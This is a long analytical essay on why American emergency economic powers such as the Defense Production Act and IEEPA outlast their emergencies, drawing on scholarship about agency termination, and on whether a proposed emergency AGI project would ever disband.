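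The armed services still used the priority powers regularly, as they continued to order aircraft and missiles for a possible war with the Soviet Union. The powers also bothered far fewer people than price controls did. A shopper noticed a price ceiling on beef every week but had no reason to know that an aircraft plant's order for aluminium went ahead of a saucepan maker's.

Most of the 19 agencies under the Office of Defense Mobilization closed. The Office turned to planning for the next war and lasted until 1958, when it became part of a new civil defence agency.

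## Emergency economic powers that stayed in American law, 1953 to 2026

The Defense Production Act was still in force at the start of December 2026, more than 73 years after the Korean armistice, and was due to expire on the 11th. The agencies that first carried it out had closed long before. Other emergency laws, including one from 1917, lasted in much the same way.

### The heirs of the Office of Defense Mobilization

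The planning office left over from the Korean War became the Office of Emergency Planning in 1961 and the Office of Emergency Preparedness in 1968. President Richard Nixon abolished it in 1973 and sent its mobilization work to the General Services Administration, which had also taken over the last surplus war plants. In 1979 President Jimmy Carter combined that work with disaster relief and civil defence in the new Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which joined the Department of Homeland Security in 2003.

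FEMA coordinates the use of the Defense Production Act, but a 2012 order by Barack Obama delegated most of the Act's powers to federal departments. The Agriculture Department handles food, for example, and the Commerce Department handles most industrial goods. Congress gave the powers to the president, as it had in 1942, so the president can change these assignments without a new law.

One of these planning offices, the Office of Emergency Preparedness, also helped run price controls. In August 1970 Congress attached a temporary law allowing price and wage controls to a renewal of the Defense Production Act. Nixon said he did not intend to use it, but exactly a year later he froze prices and wages for 90 days, and the office supplied many of the people who enforced the freeze. The controls continued in various forms until the law expired in April 1974. Congress later added a section to the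 Defense Production Act that forbids using it for price or wage control without specific approval.

### Defence orders and the pandemic

The armed services use the priority power every day. The Defense Department has estimated that it places about 300,000 rated orders a year, under a system that the Commerce Department runs. A rated order goes ahead of unrated ones, and the company that receives it passes the rating on to its suppliers. When a submarine builder places a rated order for valves, the valve maker's order for steel can also go ahead of others at the mill.

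The Covid-19 pandemic brought the Act to wider attention. In March 2020 President Donald Trump told his health secretary to use it to make General Motors accept orders for ventilators, although the company was already preparing to build them. The health department then signed a $489 million contract for 30,000 machines. In April FEMA used the Act's allocation power to stop companies from exporting certain masks and gloves without its approval. Both Trump and his successor, Joe Biden, put vaccine contracts ahead of other orders, according to *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress.

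Such orders help one buyer and hurt another. In April 2021 the head of the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine maker, publicly asked Biden to allow exports of American raw materials. American vaccine makers had priority ratings for filters and bags that the institute also needed. Putting its own citizens first was a reasonable choice for a government, but the priorities did not increase the supply of filters.

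### Six weeks without the Act

Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending, counts at least 53 renewals of the Defense Production Act up to 2018, or about one every 15 months. Some did little more than extend the expiry date, while others widened the meaning of "national defense", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the Defense Production Act*. Congress added energy in 1980, and later disaster preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure.

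The renewals became longer after 2009 and then suddenly much shorter. The dates up to 2018 come from notes to Title 50 of the U.S. Code.

| Renewal | New expiry date |
|---|---|
| 2009 | 30 September 2014 |
| 2014 | 30 September 2019 |
| 2018 | 30 September 2025 |
| November 2025, after a lapse | 30 January 2026 |
| December 2025 | 30 September 2026 |
| September 2026 | 11 December 2026 |

The Act lapsed at the end of September 2025, when Congress also failed to agree on government funding. Agencies could not make new awards under it, though companies generally kept working on those already funded, according to the law-firm blog Inside Government Contracts. The lapse ended when Trump signed a spending law on 12 November.

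The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) notes that four sections of the Act have no expiry date and stayed in force. One bans price control, one protects companies from lawsuits when they obey an order under the Act, one gives companies an antitrust defence for approved agreements, and one lets the government block foreign purchases of American companies.

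An earlier lapse, from October 1990 to August 1991, covered the whole Gulf War. President George H. W. Bush used other laws to put military orders first. One descended from the compulsory-order section of the National Defense Act of 1916. Truman had stopped his officials using that section in 1947, but Congress had left it in law. A lapse in one emergency law may therefore make little difference if an older law grants the same powers.

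At the end of November 2026, Congress had not agreed on spending beyond 11 December. Senators expected another stopgap spending bill, lasting into February or March (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). Such a bill could easily include another extension of the Act.

### From weapons to pipelines

Title III of the Defense Production Act lets the government pay companies to expand production once the president has found that their products are essential to national defence. Biden used it for clean energy and munitions. Trump has also used it for munitions, and in October 2026 he invoked the Act to raise oil production (Jeyaretnam, 2026, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*).

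Many of the energy projects draw on $1 billion that Congress set aside in July 2025. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) lists up to $425 million for 13 coal-fired power plants and $42 million for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. Officials announced several of the projects alongside Republican candidates in contested races, a few weeks before the midterm elections. Such projects can help energy supply, but the Act now also gives a president a way to fund politically useful ones.

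Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act* that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general economic tool. The budget supports this argument. Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for the Act since fiscal year 2020, including $10 billion for the pandemic. The Defense Department requested about $30.4 billion for 2027 alone.

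### The Act and AI companies

Biden applied the Act to AI in an executive order of October 2023. A company training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations had to tell the government about the training, how it protected the finished model from theft, and the results of its safety tests. The order also required reports on very large computing clusters. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it had not completed the rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Trump ended the duty without a vote in Congress, and a later president could bring back something similar the same way while the Act remains in force.

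In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act much more forcefully. The AI company Anthropic had signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025. It wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until that Friday to agree, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). Otherwise the Pentagon would either declare the company a "supply chain risk" or invoke the Act to make it adapt its model to the military's needs.

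These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is too risky to use and the second that it is too important to do without. It is also unclear whether the second would have worked. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier may reject a rated order for something it does not sell, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that a Claude without its usual limits was a different product, which it did not sell. The government could have replied that the statute allows more than the current rules do.

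The Pentagon chose the supply-chain label, so no court had to decide the question. Anthropic sued in two courts over two designations. A federal judge in San Francisco found one unlawful in August, but an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one on 25 September, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company was considering a further appeal.

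Two Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, responded to the threat by warning that using the Act against American companies would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) reported.

### A wartime power over money, 1917 to 1977

Section 5(b) of the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 let the president control foreign exchange and exports of gold. Congress wrote it for the First World War but didn't repeal it afterwards. On 6 March 1933, during a banking panic, Franklin Roosevelt used it to close every bank in the country. Herbert Hoover had considered the same step but held back, partly because of doubts about whether the law allowed it. On 9 March Congress approved what Roosevelt had done and extended section 5(b) to any national emergency the president declared.

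Presidents then found more uses for the Trading with the Enemy Act. In August 1941, before the United States entered the war, Roosevelt used it to limit instalment buying. That December, Congress let the government take ownership of foreign property as well as freeze it, in a part of the First War Powers Act that had no end date.

Because nobody ended the emergency that Truman declared in December 1950, section 5(b) remained available after the Korean War. The government used it to maintain embargoes on China, North Korea and later Cuba. In January 1968 Lyndon Johnson cited the same emergency when he limited how much American companies could invest abroad. He wanted to protect the dollar, a purpose largely unrelated to the Chinese advance in Korea that had prompted the declaration 17 years earlier.

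In 1977 Congress restricted section 5(b) to wartime and passed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act for other emergencies. To use the act, the president must declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad. The president can then freeze foreign property and block transactions, but can't use the act to close American banks. Congress also let presidents continue existing embargoes under section 5(b), and presidents have extended the one on Cuba with a short notice each year.

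The new limits were open to dispute. In 2025 Trump used the 1977 act to impose tariffs on most of the world, but the Supreme Court ruled in February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, that the act does not authorize tariffs.

### Four old emergencies and about 50 new ones

In 1973, a Senate committee under Frank Church, a Democrat, and Charles Mathias, a Republican, set out to discover which emergency powers presidents still had. Nobody had a complete list, so the committee's staff searched a copy of the federal code that the Air Force had put on a computer in Colorado. They counted 470 provisions that gave the president extra powers in an emergency.

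The committee also found four declared emergencies still in force. Roosevelt's dated from the banking panic of 1933 and Truman's from the Korean War. Nixon had declared the other two, over a postal strike in 1970 and the balance of payments in 1971. The United States had therefore been under declared emergencies for 40 years, mainly because presidents had neglected to end them.

Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. Two years later, the Act ended the powers that depended on the old emergencies, with some exceptions, including section 5(b). Any new emergency would end after a year unless the president published a notice continuing it. Congress was to consider every six months whether to end each emergency, and could end one by a majority vote of both houses, without the president's signature.

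In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in a different case that Congress could not overrule the executive without giving the president a chance to veto. Congress changed the procedure in 1985, so the president can now veto a resolution ending his own emergency, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both houses. He can extend an emergency by publishing a notice. In 2019 both houses voted to end Trump's emergency over the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the House failed to override him. The only emergency Congress has ended against some resistance from the White House is the Covid-19 emergency, and Biden signed that resolution in April 2023.

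By early 2026 about 50 emergencies were in force. Carter declared the oldest in November 1979, after Iranian students took American diplomats hostage. The hostages came home in January 1981, but presidents have kept renewing the emergency. Most of the others also support sanctions under the 1977 act. A president who did not publish the yearly renewal notice would lose the legal basis for freezing the assets of people he still wanted to punish. Renewal is therefore partly a technical requirement for sanctions that Congress could have authorized permanently.

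Congress and presidents kept export controls in the same way. In July 1940 Congress let Roosevelt restrict exports of arms, machine tools and materials for two years. It kept renewing the power, and in 1949 passed a peacetime version aimed largely at the Soviet bloc. When a later export law expired in August 2001, George W. Bush declared an emergency and kept the licensing rules in force under the 1977 act. Congress passed a permanent export law in 2018, but presidents kept renewing the emergency for years afterwards. Since October 2022 the Commerce Department has used this system to restrict China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. It loosened the rules in January 2026, when it agreed to consider some sales of Nvidia's H200 chip case by case.

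### How routine renewal works

A sunset clause is supposed to require a power's supporters to win a vote to keep it. The latest renewal of the Defense Production Act shows how easily they can do so. In September 2026, the U.S. Congress extended the Act with one sentence that replaced "September 30, 2026" with "December 11, 2026". The sentence appeared in a long government funding bill, between extensions for a food aid programme and for fees on chemicals. *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (Smith, 2026), a summary for government contractors, reports that the bill passed the Senate by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, but does not include the Act in its list of the laws the bill extended.

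A representative who wanted to keep the Act for missiles but stop its use for pipelines could not have offered an amendment, because the House took up the bill under a procedure that does not allow amendments. Voting against the bill would also have meant voting against funding the government after 30 September. Her vote for the bill would therefore be very weak evidence of her view of the Act.

Expiry dates still do some good, because the committee that oversees the Act has to review it every few years and members can demand changes in return for renewal. Warren and Kim's warning carried more weight because the Act was due to expire within months. The Congressional Research Service (2025) pointed out that short renewals can also give Congress time to negotiate amendments. They can just as easily put off the argument, though.

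The Defense Production Act's sunset clause worked best in 1953, when price and wage controls had their own expiry date and Congress could let them lapse without affecting the priority powers. Most of the Act now shares one expiry date, so letting it lapse would also end the priority powers, and the armed services would notice at once.

### The case for keeping the powers

The strongest argument for a standing law is that presidents act in emergencies whether or not a suitable law exists. Roosevelt closed the banks in 1933 under a law that barely applied, and Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 without a suitable law. Congress can write a standing law calmly and include limits on its use, compensation for owners and reports to committees. Courts can then judge the president's actions against that law.

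Speed is also a good argument for keeping emergency powers in law. In 1950 Congress took seven weeks to pass the Defense Production Act after Truman asked for it. In March 2020 Trump gave his health secretary powers under the Act five days after declaring a national emergency. Schadlow (2025), in *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*, credits the Act with filling gaps in particular emergencies but finds mixed results in strengthening the defence industry for the long term.

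Speed matters much more for ventilator parts than for upgrades to coal plants, which Congress has time to debate and pay for as usual. The argument also supports keeping a law more than an emergency agency, since the Commerce Department has handled priorities for military orders for decades without a War Production Board.

In April 2026 the House Financial Services Committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would renew the Act until September 2031. The bill would limit the priority powers to national emergencies declared by the president, natural disasters and public health emergencies. This may not restrain the president much, since he can declare a national emergency himself. A version that the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June, as a proposed amendment to the yearly defence bill, contains a firmer limit. The president could control the general distribution of a material to civilians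 for no more than a year, plus a single extension of up to 180 days if he told Congress why defence required it.

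## How scholars explain which agencies end

The economic historian Robert Higgs gave the best-known account of why laws like the Defense Production Act outlast the emergencies that prompted them. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), he argued that American government had grown through a ratchet effect. People demand action in a crisis, and officials take new powers to provide it. Officials often prefer orders to taxes, because a price ceiling or a draft notice hides what a policy costs. After the crisis the government gives up some of these powers but not all, so it enters the next crisis with more power than it had before the last one.

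Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman had made a similar argument about money in *The Growth of Public Expenditure in the United Kingdom* (1961). British government spending rose from about 9 percent of national output in 1890 to about 37 percent in 1955, largely in jumps around the two world wars. Peacock and Wiseman thought that voters in peacetime resist taxes much higher than the ones they are used to. Voters accept higher taxes during a war and are used to them by the time it ends, so ministers can then pay for things that voters would once have refused to fund. Peacock and Wiseman called this the displacement effect.

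### Spending, powers and beliefs

Spending, legal powers and beliefs about government can each change without the others. A government might keep its wartime taxes, spend them on schools and give up all control over steel. British exchange control, by contrast, cost the Treasury little, but for 40 years it limited what people could do with their own money. For reasons like this, Higgs thought spending was a poor measure of a government's reach.

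The American spending figures below come from the Office of Management and Budget's historical tables, and the employment figures from the government's counts. The shares of national output are approximate.

| Fiscal year | Federal spending ($ billion) | Share of national output | Civilian employees (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 9.5 | 10% | 1.0 |
| 1945 | 92.7 | 41% | 3.8 |
| 1948 | 29.8 | 11% | 2.1 |
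| 1953 | 76.1 | 20% | 2.6 |

Government spending was almost back to its prewar share of the economy by 1948, which doesn't fit a simple ratchet well, although the number of government employees had doubled. Some of the increase in dollar spending also went toward the continuing costs of the war. The war had left the government $278 billion in debt, according to *Postlude to War*, and interest and veterans' benefits together cost about $11 billion in 1948.

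Spending then rose again for the Korean War and the Cold War, so anyone who compares 1940 with 1953 will wrongly attribute that later increase to the Second World War. Peacock and Wiseman could reply that Americans accepted the taxes for Korea because they had already paid similar ones. That is plausible, but these spending totals can't confirm it.

The ratchet is easier to see in legal powers, such as the hundreds of emergency provisions still in American law in 1973. Beliefs are the hardest to measure, and they didn't all move the same way after the war. British voters elected a Labour government in 1945 that wanted to plan the economy, while in 1946 Americans gave control of Congress to the Republicans, who wanted to end price control. Higgs's claim about beliefs fits 1933 better, when men who had worked with the War Industries Board revived its methods to fight the Depression.

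### Counting agencies that die

In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), the political scientist Herbert Kaufman listed 175 agencies in the American executive departments in 1923 and checked which were still there in 1973. Only 27, about 15 percent, had gone. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen point out in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (2010) that Kaufman knew his choice of agencies favoured continuity. Many readers still took the result as proof that agencies hardly ever die.

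Comparing lists of agencies from two dates misses any agency that opened and closed between them. Suppose a country has 100 agencies in 1930, opens 40 more for a war in 1941, and closes 36 of those by 1947. By 1960, ten of the original 100 have closed as well. A researcher who compares the 1930 and 1960 lists finds that 90 of 100 agencies survived, while one who follows every agency finds that 94 of 140 did, or 67 percent. Kaufman's method left out nearly all the American war agencies for this reason.

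Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, tried to correct this. He used the government's official manual to follow 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, leaving out advisory bodies and research institutions. By the end of 1997, 251 of them (59 percent) had closed. Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* also gives 59 percent, but Lewis's article prints 62.

But Lewis's list starts in 1946, too late to include the War Production Board or the Office of Scientific Research and Development. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis 2004) reused his data and also removed agencies that were explicitly temporary from the start. That left 398 agencies, of which 227 had closed. All these counts are therefore weak evidence about emergency agencies, and they probably make such agencies look more durable than they are. Lewis's estimates imply that a temporary agency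 was more than three and a half times as likely to close in any given year as a similar permanent one.

A count of closures can also overstate how much government work ended. Lewis treats an agency as dead if it disappears with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all change while some of its staff and work continue. It is hard to say whether the War Production Board would count as dead in November 1945, since Truman changed its name and purpose but moved almost the whole organization to its successor. Lewis accepts that the government rarely gives up a function when it closes an agency.

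*Do innovative organisations survive longer than non-innovative organisations?* (Glor, 2013) cites a count by Guy Peters and Brian Hogwood of 2,245 changes to federal bodies between 1933 and 1982, a period that includes the war years. Only 14 percent of the changes were outright terminations, while in 49 percent another organization succeeded the old one.

Closure rates also differ between countries. Glor reports a study of German federal agencies in which only 22 of 140 closed between 1949 and 2006. Some of the difference may come from definitions, because the researchers counted an agency as closed only if it vanished from a directory or changed both its name and its location.

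### What raises the risk

Lewis estimated how different conditions affect an agency's risk of closing in a given year, if it has lasted until then. If 100 agencies enter their fifth year and six close during it, the risk that year is 6 percent. An agency's risk rose by about 67 percent, for example from 6 percent to 10, when the president was from a different party than the president who was in office when it was founded. Agencies created by statute had about half the risk of those created by executive action. Risk was also much higher in wartime, probably because presidents reorganize the government to fight.

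Carpenter and Lewis expected an agency's risk of being closed to start low, rise as bad news arrives, and fall once the worst agencies have gone. They reasoned that politicians can't easily tell how good a new agency is, and learn about it mostly from occasional scandals or disasters. Because closing an agency is difficult and hard to reverse, politicians wait for evidence before acting. Carpenter and Lewis therefore doubted the economist Anthony Downs's 1967 view that an agency becomes safer every year as it gathers supporters.

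The data broadly fit this pattern. The article's statistical models put the peak at different ages, five years and twelve, but the War Production Board closed before reaching either. Carpenter and Lewis also found that agencies were less likely to be closed when the government ran a large deficit, since closing them costs money at first. Truman closed several war agencies within weeks of victory, despite years of enormous borrowing, because their work was finished. The model explains little about that kind of closure, and is probably a better guide to an agency whose task has no obvious end.

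Boin and colleagues studied agencies that more closely resemble the wartime ones, 63 bodies founded during Roosevelt's first term, in the emergency of the Depression. More than half lasted 12 years or less, and 16 still existed in 2007. The eight relief organizations lasted about eight years on average, compared with 31 for the others. Boin and colleagues think the relief organizations closed because poverty and unemployment had eased.

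Some design features had opposite effects on younger and older agencies. Having a board or commission in charge made an agency more likely to be ended in its first six and a half years or so, and less likely afterwards. Founders who choose a design to make an agency last, or to make it end, may therefore get the opposite result.

### What stayed in ordinary government

*Administrative War* (Cuéllar 2014) argues that the war transformed the American administrative state, including parts of the government that a count of agency closures leaves out. The war agencies closed, but the government had become used to working in new ways. Before the war, fewer than a tenth of American workers paid federal income tax. By the end of the war, the country had mass taxation, courts accepted that Congress could give agencies very broad powers, and officials could routinely demand a company's records. The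 White House also supervised agencies more closely.

The price office left behind a legal precedent that made it easier for Congress to create similar powers later. In 1944 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Albert Yakus, a Boston meat dealer who had sold beef above the ceiling price. He had argued that Congress could not give an administrator such wide authority. The ceilings ended in 1946, but lawyers could still cite the ruling in cases about other agencies. The ruling was not a residual power, because it didn't let anyone set prices.

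Cuéllar thinks the government preserved an illusion that most of the wartime changes were temporary. "Illusion" seems a little strong to me, because the changes that shoppers and manufacturers noticed most did end. He also stresses that the new system had limits. The government avoided direct control of industry, and the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 turned parts of the wartime framework into general rules that agencies had to follow. The Cold War probably did much to preserve the changes that lasted, since it gave the government a continuing reason to collect high taxes and sign defence contracts.

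### The cases compared

The table below compares ten American, British and Japanese cases. "Organized opponents" means people who campaigned to end the body or its powers. "Partly" marks mixed cases, such as an office that employed both career officials and people on leave from business. Another historian might reasonably change several entries.

| Case and outcome | Clear end to the emergency | Legal expiry date | Staff with jobs to return to | Organized opponents | Continuing shortage | Governing party that wanted the powers | Ready successor |
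|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| War Industries Board: stopped work in seven weeks | Yes | No | Yes | Few | No | No | No |
| War Production Board: closed in 11 weeks, but its powers continued | Yes | Powers only | Yes | Few | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| National War Labor Board: closed in under five months | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| Office of Scientific Research and Development: most work over within a year | Yes | No | Yes | Few | No | At first | Partly |
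| Office of Price Administration: most ceilings gone in 15 months | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | For another year | Partly |
| Ministry of Food (Britain): merged after ten years | No | Powers only | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ministry of Supply (Britain): closed after 14 years | No | Powers only | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Ministry of Munitions (Japan): renamed in 11 days, but most officials stayed | Yes | No | No | Few | Yes | Yes, and so did the occupiers | Yes |
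| Korean War price control (United States): ended before the armistice | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No | No |
| Defence priorities since 1950 (United States): still in force | No | Yes, often renewed | No | Few | Partly | Yes | Yes |

**Clear end to the emergency.** In 1918 and 1945 everyone could see that the fighting was over, and most of the American agencies that depended on it closed soon afterwards. Japan's Ministry of Munitions fits this explanation worst. Few emergencies end as clearly as a war that ends in surrender, but most of the ministry's officials were soon allocating coal and steel in an agency with a different name.

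**A legal expiry date** only partly explains which agencies end. The War Industries Board and the research office closed without one. The priority power in the Defense Production Act fits this explanation worst, because it has survived more than 50 expiry dates. A date mattered more when organized opponents were ready to use it, as they were against price control in 1946. Boin and colleagues found that sunset clauses had no statistically significant effect on how long the New Deal bodies lasted, though only 11 of the 63 had one.

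**Staff with jobs to return to**

Baruch, Krug and Bush all had jobs to return to, and all three wanted to close their agencies. But the War Production Board is a poor example of powers ending, because Truman gave its controls to the people who were willing to stay.

Organized opposition best explains the end of price control. It doesn't explain the end of the research office, which had almost no opponents and closed after its own director persuaded the president not to keep it.

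Continuing shortage is the explanation that best fits the table as a whole. Britain's Ministry of Food lasted about as long as food rationing, and price control ended in 1953, after inflation had faded. The Office of Price Administration fits this explanation worst. Truman lifted price ceilings on meat in October 1946 partly because shops had so little of it. A shortage gives officials a reason to keep a control, but it can also make the control so unpopular or so hard to enforce that they have to drop it.

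The governing party's wishes mattered in Britain, where Labour wanted to plan production in peacetime. The Ministry of Supply is the exception, because the Conservatives won office promising to remove controls but kept the ministry for another eight years. In the United States, Boin and colleagues found that a Democratic president and Congress abolished 83 percent of the New Deal bodies that ended, although Democrats had also founded them. This seems to conflict with Lewis's finding about unfriendly presidents. Perhaps an agency with a lasting task usually closes only under a government that opposes it, but one whose emergency has passed can be closed by its supporters.

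Nearly every row fits the pattern that an agency's powers survive when a successor is ready, but this explanation is partly circular. Truman gave the War Production Board a successor because he had already decided to keep its controls, so the successor can't explain that decision. The National War Labor Board fits the pattern worst, since Truman immediately replaced it with a board that could not settle strikes as the old one had.

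In the cases in the table, an office is easier to close when the war has clearly ended and its staff want to leave. These conditions do much less to end the office's powers, which tend to last while some important group still needs them and few people are angry enough to stop them.

### How far ten cases can go

Seven factors could combine in 128 ways even if every entry were a plain yes or no, and the table has only ten rows. Several factors also occur together. For example, the agencies with the clearest end to their emergency were often those whose leaders had other jobs, so it is hard to tell which factor mattered more.

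The cases are not independent either. Truman was involved in six of them. The people who planned reconversion in 1944 had studied the closing of the War Industries Board, and one of them, Baruch, had run the board. American New Dealers in Tokyo helped build the controls that Japan's trade officials used after 1945. These are also large, famous agencies, and smaller offices that closed quietly or stayed open for decades might look quite different.

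A few cases can still refute a sweeping claim. The research office shows that an emergency agency's leader may work to close it, and the Defense Production Act shows that an expiry date doesn't guarantee an ending. But nobody could use these ten cases to estimate the chance that the next emergency agency will close within five years, or how much an expiry date would change that chance.

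## Whether an emergency AGI agency would disband

The wartime cases suggest checking whether plans for an AGI agency settle who decides that the emergency is over and who takes over the agency's powers and property. They don't show how likely such an agency would be to close. People who have planned for a single AGI project, meaning one programme with a monopoly on developing AGI, have written much more about running it than about ending it.

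### What the proposals provide for

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, thought that secrecy and military control would make the public distrust such a programme. They preferred an open, civilian effort like the Apollo moon programme, and estimated that either model would cost about $100 billion a year today. They did not discuss how their preferred programme would end. Its tasks would include educating the public about AI and expanding the electricity supply, neither of which has an obvious end point.

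Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson wrote *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) for Forethought, a research group that studies how the world might handle advanced AI. Their best guess, which they called very uncertain, was that merging Western countries' AGI work would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. A government could limit the merged project's authority and let many companies sell services based on its models. But it could drop these rules later, whereas a company with competitors has to keep selling to survive. They asked what would stop the project from ignoring its limits "once it has huge amounts of power". They did not propose an end date for the project.

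Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, took no position on whether the American government should centralize AGI development, but asked how to make a centralized project safer. Under her plan, Congress would give a civilian board of technical experts the power to approve or block the training of larger models. She wants the project's leaders to plan for its "end-state" from the beginning, by which she mostly means handling threats from hostile countries and using an American lead without violence. She also wants a plan for an attempted coup by people inside the project, which might require emergency shutdowns or military intervention. But she sets no expiry date for the project and leaves the wider problem of concentrated power outside her scope. The board could halt the project's work for as long as it thought necessary, but nobody would have the job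 of closing the project.

### A treaty with a deadline

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty that sets a deadline. Its author expects many of the details to be wrong, and Forethought published it as work in progress but does not plan to continue it.

The treaty would create an organisation with nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would agree not to train the most advanced models outside the project without its approval. The project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI. The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares and the other founders 15 percent between them, with the rest set aside for other countries and investors. Countries would vote in proportion to their shares. Most decisions would need a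 simple majority, so the United States could usually decide alone, but major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes.

All this would be an interim arrangement. The members would have to agree definitive terms within five years of AGI's development or in 2045, whichever came sooner. If the project built AGI in 2043, they would have only two years.

The draft defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks, at any level of expertise, more cheaply than people can. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when a system had reached that point. Suppose that in 2031 the project's AI designs drugs and writes software better than anyone alive, but caring for the elderly with it still costs more than employing a nurse. The committee could reasonably find that AGI had not arrived. The five-year clock would then not start, and the 2045 date would be the only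 limit, even though the project might already be the most powerful organisation in the world.

The deadline is also for agreeing new terms, not for closing the project. The members could agree to continue it or fail to agree on anything. Amending the treaty would take two-thirds of the votes, so the United States could block any change by itself. The draft has no fallback if the date passes without a deal. In June 1946, when Truman and Congress could not agree on a price control law, the controls lapsed. Under the draft, a disagreement might instead leave the interim terms in place, which would suit whichever country those terms favoured.

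Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) justifies an interim arrangement on the grounds that designing good institutions for a world with AGI is very hard, and that people should be able to do it better later, after more thought and with AI to help. That is sensible, but it means the project's own systems might advise on whether the project should continue.

### No such project yet in the United States

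Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, noted that no national government was publicly known to be running an effort to build the most advanced AI. This still appears to be true of the United States at the start of December 2026, though the public might not know about a secret project, just as it did not know about the Manhattan Project until August 1945.

The American body whose name most suggests an emergency AGI agency is the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced in October 2026. It is a task force that coordinates federal policy under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Fortune, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*). It followed a voluntary accord with AI companies, and Clayton may let them set up a body to regulate themselves (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). The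 task force began work that month with a 120-day clock (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), which appears to be a deadline for reporting, not an end date.

The government is also spending more than $5 billion on the Genesis Mission, which the Energy Department leads. Its 278 projects use AI to speed up scientific research (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*), so it is not an attempt to build AGI either.

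The task force somewhat resembles the War Industries Board in its first months, because it coordinates companies that have agreed to cooperate. A president could close it as easily as Wilson closed the Board, but Wilson had also strengthened the Board within eight months of founding it.

Bostrom would rather leave AGI to companies whose shares people and governments around the world could buy. The host government would regulate them but promise not to nationalize them. There would then be no emergency agency to close, though the companies could also continue indefinitely.

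### Intelsat and the atomic bomb

Forethought took the idea of an interim treaty from Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded it under interim agreements in 1964. The United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes, and the rules prevented its share from ever falling below 50.5 percent. In return, the United States promised to negotiate definitive terms later, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

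It kept the promise. Talks began in February 1969, and the new agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40 percent and ended management of the system by COMSAT, an American company, after a transition that lasted until 1979. The renegotiation changed who controlled Intelsat but did not close it, and it continued until its privatization in 2001.

The United States agreed to this because everyone expected its technical lead to shrink. It cared most about early decisions, such as which kind of satellite to use, so it accepted less influence later in exchange for control at the start. Even so, its negotiators tried to extend the interim period as long as possible. Forethought accepts that the United States might refuse a similar bargain over AGI if it expected its lead to grow.

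The Manhattan Project's work also passed to a new agency. The army had taken over atomic research from Vannevar Bush's office in 1943. Before the bomb was ready, the government set up an Interim Committee to advise the president on nuclear energy. Hastings-Woodhouse cites it as a precedent for civilian oversight, although its advice was not binding. In August 1946 Congress created a permanent Atomic Energy Commission under civilian control, as many of the project's scientists had wanted. The Commission took over the laboratories, factories, materials and weapons at the start of 1947, and the army's organisation closed later that year.

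The emergency agency therefore ended within about two years of Japan's surrender, but its work continued under the Commission, which made many more bombs during the Cold War. Congress abolished the Commission in 1974, and its weapons laboratories now belong to the Department of Energy. Although Bush closed down or handed over everything his office had started, the most dangerous part became a permanent government programme.

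### Why the wartime record is encouraging

Truman could close several war agencies within weeks of Japan's surrender partly because officials had planned for it. Governments could plan how to end an AGI project before they set it up, when they would have more time.

Such a project would probably also borrow its staff. The leading AI researchers work for companies and universities, and many would want to go back, as Baruch's commodity chiefs and Bush's scientists did. If the project hired companies to develop AGI, as Forethought proposes, the government could end much of the work by letting the contracts expire.

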